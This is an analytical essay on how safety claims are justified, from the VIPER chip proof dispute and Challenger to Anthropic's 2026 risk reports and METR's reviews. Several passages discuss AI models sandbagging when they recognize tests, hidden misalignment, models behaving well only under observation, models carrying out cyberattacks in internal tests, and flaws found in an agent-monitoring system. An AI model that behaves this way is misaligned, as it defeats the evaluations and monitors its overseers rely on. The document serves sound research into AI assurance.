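In the 1980s, three scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. They kept it simple so that they could reason about it mathematically, and described it at four levels of detail.

| Level | What it describes | State of the formal proof in the late 1980s |
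|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction on the memory and main registers | Starting point |
| Major-state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Complete: matches the top level |
| Block model | The instruction decoder, arithmetic unit, memory and other units | Unfinished: behaviour derived, but not compared with the top level |
| Gate-level circuit | The logic gates | None |

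The University of Cambridge worked on the proofs under contract. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Avra Cohn explained that her finished proof covered only the order of events. Both levels of description used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would have succeeded however the unit did arithmetic. The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against it could show that resetting worked.

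Cohn found errors in the top two descriptions, but the chips did not seem to have them. The manufacturers were already building the chips when her work began, and had apparently used different design documents. Her proofs therefore had only an informal connection to the product.

The sales material made much stronger claims. In a December 1987 brochure, Charter Technologies advertised VIPER as having "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another company wrote that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. Cohn said this claim could be called false, depending on what "proven" means. Two of the designers, Cullyer and Pygott (1987), had already written in *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* that formal methods proved the gate-level versions correct. Pygott had checked the gates by "intelligent exhaustion". His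 report on the technique had "Formal Proof" in its title, but Cohn classed it as simulation because she reserved "proof" for a chain of valid logical steps. Brock and Hunt (1990), in *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*, concluded that some levels were consistent with each other but that nobody had completed the verification.

Charter, whose own brochure had made the claim, then sued the Ministry of Defence. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the case didn't reach court only because Charter went bankrupt.

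MacKenzie's *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991) traces the controversy to a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Logicians tend to mean a sequence of formulas that a machine could check, while mathematicians accept a rigorous argument that convinces other experts. His *Proof and the computer* (1996) adds that commerce and regulation tempt people to claim certainty. In 1986, for example, a British government advisory council called for mathematical proof wherever a system's failure could kill more than ten people.

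The disagreement over "proof" may explain the claim about the gates, but not why the brochure left out Cohn's assumptions, such as that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction. The commercial motive is a more convincing explanation for that omission. But people can make this kind of mistake without a commercial motive. The organizers of the neural network verification contest, who had nothing to sell, listed one tool's "high-confidence but unsound" answers in the same column as proofs.

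### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber rings sealed the joint, and the designers had not expected gas to damage them. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded a ring. The engineers calculated that a ring could survive deeper erosion and accepted the risk. More damage followed on later flights, and with each safe return the engineers came to consider a wider range of damage normal.

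In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process *normalization of deviance*. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed procedure and documented each decision, although she had expected to find managers who broke the rules.

The term "safety factor" changed its meaning at NASA. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials said there was a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, objected that a safety factor means a structure can carry more than its expected load without damage. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no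 safety factor, even if it is still standing.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan had explained the accident by culture rather than power. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them, so the danger had not become normal to everyone. Vaughan's concept is also easier to apply in hindsight. Engineers accept small deviations all the time, most of which never cause an accident, and the concept alone does not identify the dangerous ones in advance. Still, the official inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in much the same way.

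Better data analysis could have helped in 1986. Among the flights with damaged rings, there is no obvious link between damage and temperature. When the inquiry included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Among the learned components, the X-15's adaptive controller fits Vaughan's account best. Engineers knew that it tended to oscillate and had judged this harmless. When the ACAS Xu team accepted 35 failures of one property, its decision resembled a single step in such a process, except that the team published the failures and its reasons. The account fits the SafeOpt heuristics less well, because their users had seen no warning signs to explain away.

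### Downer on where aviation's figures come from

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist of technology John Downer asks how regulators can know, before an airliner enters service, that a critical system will fail less than once in a billion hours. No feasible test can establish this, as Butler and Finelli had shown for software. Yet airliners have proved extremely reliable, so the experts must be getting something right.

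Downer answers that manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new airliner resembles earlier models that have flown for many millions of hours, and investigators study each accident so that manufacturers can correct the cause. Experts then judge how much of the earlier models' record applies to the new design. On this view, the calculations in a certification file mostly express that judgement in numbers.

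Tests depend on judgement too. In an earlier study, Downer examined tests in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. Experts disagreed about how many birds to use, how large they should be and where they should hit, because each choice depends on an assumption about real flocks. Some accidents come from reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong. In 1988 part of the cabin roof tore off an old Boeing 737 in flight, although its designers had expected any tear to stay small and release the air pressure safely. Downer argues that even a perfectly run organization could not rule out such accidents.

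Downer's argument can make tests sound less useful than they are. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in a ground test just short of the required load, and Airbus strengthened it. A target that tests can't prove can still improve a design, since engineers who aim for one failure in a billion hours have to add backup systems. A long service record can also mislead. Boeing developed the 737 MAX from a 1960s design but added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They support Downer's claim that certification rests on judgement, and show that this judgement can fail badly when a new part makes an old record irrelevant.

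If Downer is right, machine learning threatens the part of aviation safety that works best, which is judging new designs by the flight records of earlier ones. A neural network has few predecessors with a long record in flight. Retraining can also change all of its behaviour at once, so experts have less reason to assume that the previous version's record still applies.

### What practitioners said in 2026

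*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, about generative AI both as a tool for writing software and as a part of products. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else, but they disagreed about how to establish this. Some measure results in use, some rely on staged tests and reviews, some accept a bounded error rate, and some treat the AI as untrusted and build safeguards around it. Two companies can therefore both call a system trustworthy based on quite different evidence.

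One interviewee, a design owner at a renewable energy provider, advised, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". The study prints only this fragment, without the question or the rest of the answer, so his meaning is uncertain. It sounds like advice to hide a learned component from customers or regulators, who could then not ask about its training data. However, the remark appears among comments on quality checks, and he also recommended separating AI from the rest of the system. He may have meant only that a learned component should get no special treatment and should be accepted on evidence. "Prove" is also unclear, but he may have meant a good test record, since he said elsewhere in the interview that he favoured probabilistic systems and compared AI to a weather forecast.

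Other interviewees described the change more directly. A software architect for driver-assistance systems, who works towards a target of one failure per 100 million hours, said that "we don't have trustworthiness at all" except in very limited uses, because the methods for demonstrating it lag behind the products. A defence architect said success is "no longer digital, on or off", and that without more flexible definitions "you're always going to fail". He was recommending a new standard partly because the technology could not meet the old one, a practice that critics of AI companies call "safety revisionism". He was open about this, though, and added that his customers struggle to define an acceptable error rate.

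An engineering consultant described a case in which engineers gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the usual test cycle. The problem came to light in a controlled trial, when the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

These interviews show that some experienced people see the change clearly, but not how many do. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and only about a third worked in safety-critical or regulated fields. Few participants were lawyers or compliance staff, who might have said more about what companies tell regulators. The researchers used AI to summarize the interviews but took quotations from the transcripts.

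### Researchers who argue for probabilities

Some researchers want to replace the old kind of guarantee, and say so. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, contrast a "binary" view, in which engineers find the exact boundary of safe operation and stay inside it, with a "probabilistic" view, which they favour for complex systems with AI. They propose a guarantee of the form

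Pr( error rate ≤ *ε* ) > 1 − *δ*,

where *ε* and *δ* are small. They state plainly that this is weaker than a proof that failures never happen, and also weaker than a proof that no failure happens with a given probability. In their view, the first is infeasible because the environment is too uncertain, and practical methods for a tight version of the second do not exist.

To obtain a safety guarantee, Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a monitor that groups a network's past decisions into boxes of similar cases. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls in a box of good ones and rejects it if it falls in a box of bad ones. If 300 fresh decisions in a box are all correct, the rule of three supports an error rate below 1% in that box. They left to future work the step from single boxes to a guarantee for the whole component.

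He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, call for a "paradigm shift" for robots and driverless cars. Instead of proving that a system is safe in every scenario *s*, engineers would prove that

E[ *f*(*s*) ] < *θ*,

where *f*(*s*) is 1 if the system fails in the scenario and 0 otherwise, and *θ* is the highest acceptable failure rate. They would then lower *θ* step by step as the system improved. He and colleagues argue that proofs based on barrier functions or similar models need assumptions about the environment that are hard to justify. If engineers make these assumptions broad enough to cover every rare case, the proof becomes so cautious that it is of little use.

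Their alternative is to sample scenarios directly, which also requires assuming that the sample matches real conditions. They cite aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour as a precedent for such a threshold. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the limit excludes software faults and, if Downer is right, nobody has ever shown by sampling that it is met.

Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in her keynote paper *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) that most software was never proved correct and that developers should aim for justified confidence that it suits its purpose. She proposes that they record each property in a *credential* with four parts: the property, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. For the braking car, they would record the required 2-metre gap, the proof with its assumptions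 and the 3,000 test stops as separate entries, so a reader could see whether "safe" referred to a requirement, a theorem or a test result.

Shaw's examples also show how a change can escape notice. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. In its first analysis, as Shaw summarises it, the company said it had validated its code in February and had released only data since then. A neural network's weights are also data in this sense, so a company that retests only when its code changes could miss a complete change in the network's behaviour.

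Conformal prediction and randomized smoothing both have rigorous theorems about probabilities, so Shaw goes too far when she calls the statistical basis of machine learning "unsound" and unfit for rigorous reasoning.

A probability backed by representative tests can limit the failure rate more tightly than a proof, as the braking car shows. The proof covers every stop in which the brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s². If 2% of real stops happen on roads too slippery for this, the proof alone guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 2%. If the 3,000 test stops without a failure included wet and dry roads in their usual proportions, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

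The test result no longer applies if the car moves to a rainier city, but engineers can still use the proof to see which stops it covers and what to change. With wet-road braking of 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 54 metres to stop, so slowing to that speed in the rain lets it stop 6 metres short of an obstacle reported at 60 metres. A proof could support a failure rate of one in a billion, which testing cannot, if engineers had equally strong evidence that its assumptions hold.

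## Safety claims for frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude models. Unlike the braking car, they consist almost entirely of learned components and never had a worst-case guarantee.

Borrowing the term "safety case" from older engineering fields risks suggesting stronger evidence than exists for frontier AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases are becoming central to AI governance. Like engineers in older fields, they tie a safety case to a given context of use. For a reactor's protection system, that context is one plant, but a general-purpose model may help with a school essay in one conversation and run commands on a company's servers in the next.

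### Anthropic's risk reports of 2026

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. The table splits one claim from the February report and two from the August report into the six parts of a safety claim. It lists the assumptions each claim depends on, whether or not Anthropic stated them. *Misalignment* means that a model's behaviour serves ends its developer did not intend.

| Part of the claim | February: automated research | August: hidden misalignment | August: speed of AI research |
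|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model, "Model 2" | Anthropic's research, with AI's help |
| Property | No catastrophe results from a model automating research and development | The models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice | AI has not yet doubled the speed |
| Operating domain | Research in any field | Use inside and outside the company | Anthropic's own work in mid-2026 |
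| Strength | The risk is "very low" | Such misalignment is "very unlikely" | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Assumptions | Harm requires full automation, and staff can judge how close it is | Behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use, and earlier models are a good guide to new ones | The company's indicators track overall progress |
| Evidence | Includes a survey of staff who use the models | Earlier models, training experiments, a review of the training process and an alignment assessment | Internal indicators |

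All three combine empirical claims with expert judgement, and their wording does not suggest a proof. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, whereas the brochure that sold VIPER as proved left out its assumptions. But a reader cannot tell from the words "very unlikely" alone whether they mean one chance in 20 or one in 1,000, which is a large difference when the outcome is a catastrophe.

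Anthropic gives four arguments that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that it is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the review of how Anthropic trained these models each suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments supports alone, so it depends on how they combine.

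Suppose that each of the stronger arguments has a 20% chance of missing a misaligned model, and each of the weaker ones a 40% chance. If they fail independently, the probability that all four miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.6%. If a single cause can make them all fail, the probability could be as high as 20%. One such cause might be a model that behaves well whenever it seems to be under test, because both stronger arguments rely on observed behaviour. Mobileye's argument for its three perception systems needed the same kind of independence.

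SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August document raised a risk rating for smaller harms, such as models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent incidents, including one it had disclosed in June, in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

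### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

An *inability argument* holds that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a particular harm. Lee and colleagues describe a published template that applies this argument to cyberattacks. Analysts identify the skills an attack would require and test the model on tasks that need those skills, or on easier substitutes. If the model fails even the easier tasks, the analysts conclude that it could not carry out the attack.

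Testers infer that a model cannot do something from the fact that it did not do it in their tests. This inference is strong only if they tried hard enough. Suppose that a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 200 on average. There is a 95% chance that ten attempts will all fail, but a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. Better instructions, more computing time or a set of software tools may also raise the success rate, so testers have to put in about as much effort as a determined attacker would.

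Outside testers seldom have that much time. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed how well it could do AI research. METR had ten working days of access and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

Safety claims based on these tests also depend on the model performing as well as it can. Unlike a car's brakes, a language model may detect from its input that it is being tested and underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose analysts initially estimate a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and their tests would reveal the skill 95% of the time. If the tests don't reveal it, the estimate drops to 0.6%. But if there is also a 20% chance that a model with the skill would recognize the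 tests and underperform, the estimate drops only to 2.6%. More tests of the same kind could never bring it below 2.2%, because sandbagging would hide the skill in all of them.

Testers can also look for sandbagging by reading a model's reasoning, which might mention a test. Anthropic let METR see the reasoning that Mythos 5.1 wrote before its answers. The August report separately claims that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists among its limitations that this could be wrong.

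Finally, the model has to stay as it was when tested. A developer may retrain it, and a customer may connect it to new tools. Lee and colleagues add that a company often builds its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. Under the National Research Council committee's rule that a modified system is a new system, each change would require new tests. Anthropic also warns that relevant skills might appear suddenly as models grow, so an inability argument for one model provides little assurance about the next.

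The February claim about automated research shows that such an argument can reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. METR (2026) published a review in May. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 20 people had all answered "no", the survey would still have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with 14% of similar staff answering "yes".

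METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before automating it completely, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

### METR's November assessments

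By August, the speed of AI research had become the main issue. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's report with the one METR received in confidence. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

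METR read both versions of the report. From the private figures, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

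The numerical difference is tiny, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" would have thought that the company was safely below the threshold. The statement was accurate as a best guess, but it left out how uncertain that guess was.

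METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but they found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further, judging from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, in a securities filing that Cotra quotes.

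The review was part of a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR staff examined data that outsiders don't normally see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their list of this data, which includes training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR staff also held about 15 interviews, but they did not ask to use the unreleased models.

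Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

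The published evidence is fairly weak support for a factor of two, but METR also relied on evidence that was not published. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outside readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's reputation when judging the claim.

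METR reviewed other Anthropic documents in 2026 with different access, so the phrase "reviewed by METR" can refer to very different evidence. In March, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August claims about misalignment in what they called a "relatively lightweight" review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

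| Subject and month | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment claims, October | Anthropic's internal report alone | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Speed of AI research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

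METR reads confidential files, as aviation regulators do, but it works by invitation, whereas a regulator can demand documents by law and refuse a certificate. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. It takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

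Anthropic broadly agrees with the findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own views. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The company would not give them to the committee either. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

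This reasoning is partly about safety, because if the details did help competitors go faster, publishing them would worsen the problem METR was investigating. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied to which passage. The argument justifies keeping the details from the public much better than it justifies withholding them from a legislature that can read them in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in exchange for the investigation, but thinks the US Congress should ask for the full report.

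### The dispute over borrowed terms

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", their term for replacing the methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones that make it easier to deploy AI quickly. They are mainly concerned with military uses, and say terms such as "safety cases" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) have lost their meaning.

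Khlaaf and Myers West's main argument is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should supply the numbers and leave the decision to society. Khlaaf and Myers West write that no such public decision exists for AI, and that the companies have therefore set their own thresholds.

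The August risk report lists updates to the company's own thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A threshold can be well reasoned, but the company has a conflict of interest in setting it, measuring its own progress towards it and choosing what to publish.

Khlaaf and Myers West's charge of revisionism is less convincing where it implies that older fields kept strictly to their thresholds, because aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours left out software faults. They also reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk because AI systems fail differently from people. However, the UN's driving rules, which governments negotiated, use a careful human driver as their standard.

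Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, take a more constructive view. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out how engineers develop a critical system such as an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the ways in which sensors fail.
2. State what the system must do.
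3. Look for hazards, such as an uncommanded dive.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Combine everything in a safety case.

Any learned component makes it hard to specify and verify how a system works. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know where people will use it, and so can do little about the environment or its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies that build applications must address them, and ask which general claims about a model would help those companies most. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

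They also complained that the AI safety frameworks of the time relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Critical systems usually have a separate guard that limits the damage when a component fails. Anthropic's August report does describe such guards, including automated monitoring, restricted computing environments, human or automated checks on code changes, and classifiers that block dangerous actions. But classifiers are also learned components, and guards can have flaws. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use.

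Lee and colleagues, who design templates for AI safety cases, agree that classical methods do not transfer unchanged. Unlike aircraft engineers, who design to a specification, AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. Often nobody can say what the right output would have been, so in a safety case developers may argue only that the system is "no worse than baseline", although nobody certified the baseline. Lee and colleagues concede that this weakens the argument's deductive foundation.

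They respond that a safety case is still useful because it makes people state their claims, evidence and comparisons explicitly. They want developers to update it whenever the model or the test results change, and separate organizations to check it and keep a record of each version. Explicit claims address the worry about vague terms fairly well, since a reader who can see that a claim rests on a comparison is less likely to mistake it for a proof, but they do not settle who should choose the threshold. The worked example, a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, also has a much clearer context than a general-purpose model.

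### Guaranteed Safe AI

Other researchers want stronger guarantees rather than better arguments from tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a three-part scheme. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A formal *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

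The braking car is a small example. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking, and its specification is the 2-metre gap. Suppose that a frontier model designs a new braking controller and writes a proof that it keeps the gap. A small conventional program can check the proof line by line and reject it if it is invalid, so engineers don't need to trust the frontier model or understand how it works. They only have to make sure that the car runs the same controller that the proof describes. Developers of neural network verifiers have found this harder than it sounds.

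An obvious objection is that a proof about a model of the world does not cover the world. Let *ε* be the proved limit on the probability of a violation, and let *d* be the largest error in the probability that the world model gives to any event. Then

Pr(violation in the real world) ≤ *ε* + *d*.

If *ε* is one in a billion but *d* is one in 1,000, the real-world guarantee is only about one in 1,000, however good the verifier is.

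Dalrymple and colleagues answer that their scheme allows probabilistic bounds. A world model can include wet roads and their frequency, so that the proof limits the overall failure rate. This deals with uncertainty that the designers know about, but the probabilities still have to come from measurements. Even if no unmodelled condition appears in 3,000 stops, such a condition could still occur in almost one stop in 1,000.

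Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they criticize, but say it covers only the environment, the safety requirements and verification, which are three of their eight steps. It leaves out the search for hazards, the check that the requirements address them and the overall safety case, which they consider the hardest and most failure-prone parts. They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and trace the failures to requirements that did not address a hazard, such as the failure of a single sensor on the 737 MAX. A better verifier would therefore strengthen the step that has caused the least trouble in aviation, although verification is far harder for learned components than for ordinary flight software.

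Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is pursuing this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. Tools from other projects, including TorchLean and the verifiers that check learned barrier functions, could also be part of such a scheme.

These tools work for machines whose state can be described by a few numbers. A general-purpose model's environment includes its users, and nobody has equations that predict what a person will do with an answer about chemistry or computer security. Nobody has written a formal specification that separates helpful answers from harmful ones in every conversation, either. For now, the scheme is much better suited to a frontier model that designs a braking controller than to one that answers questions from the public.
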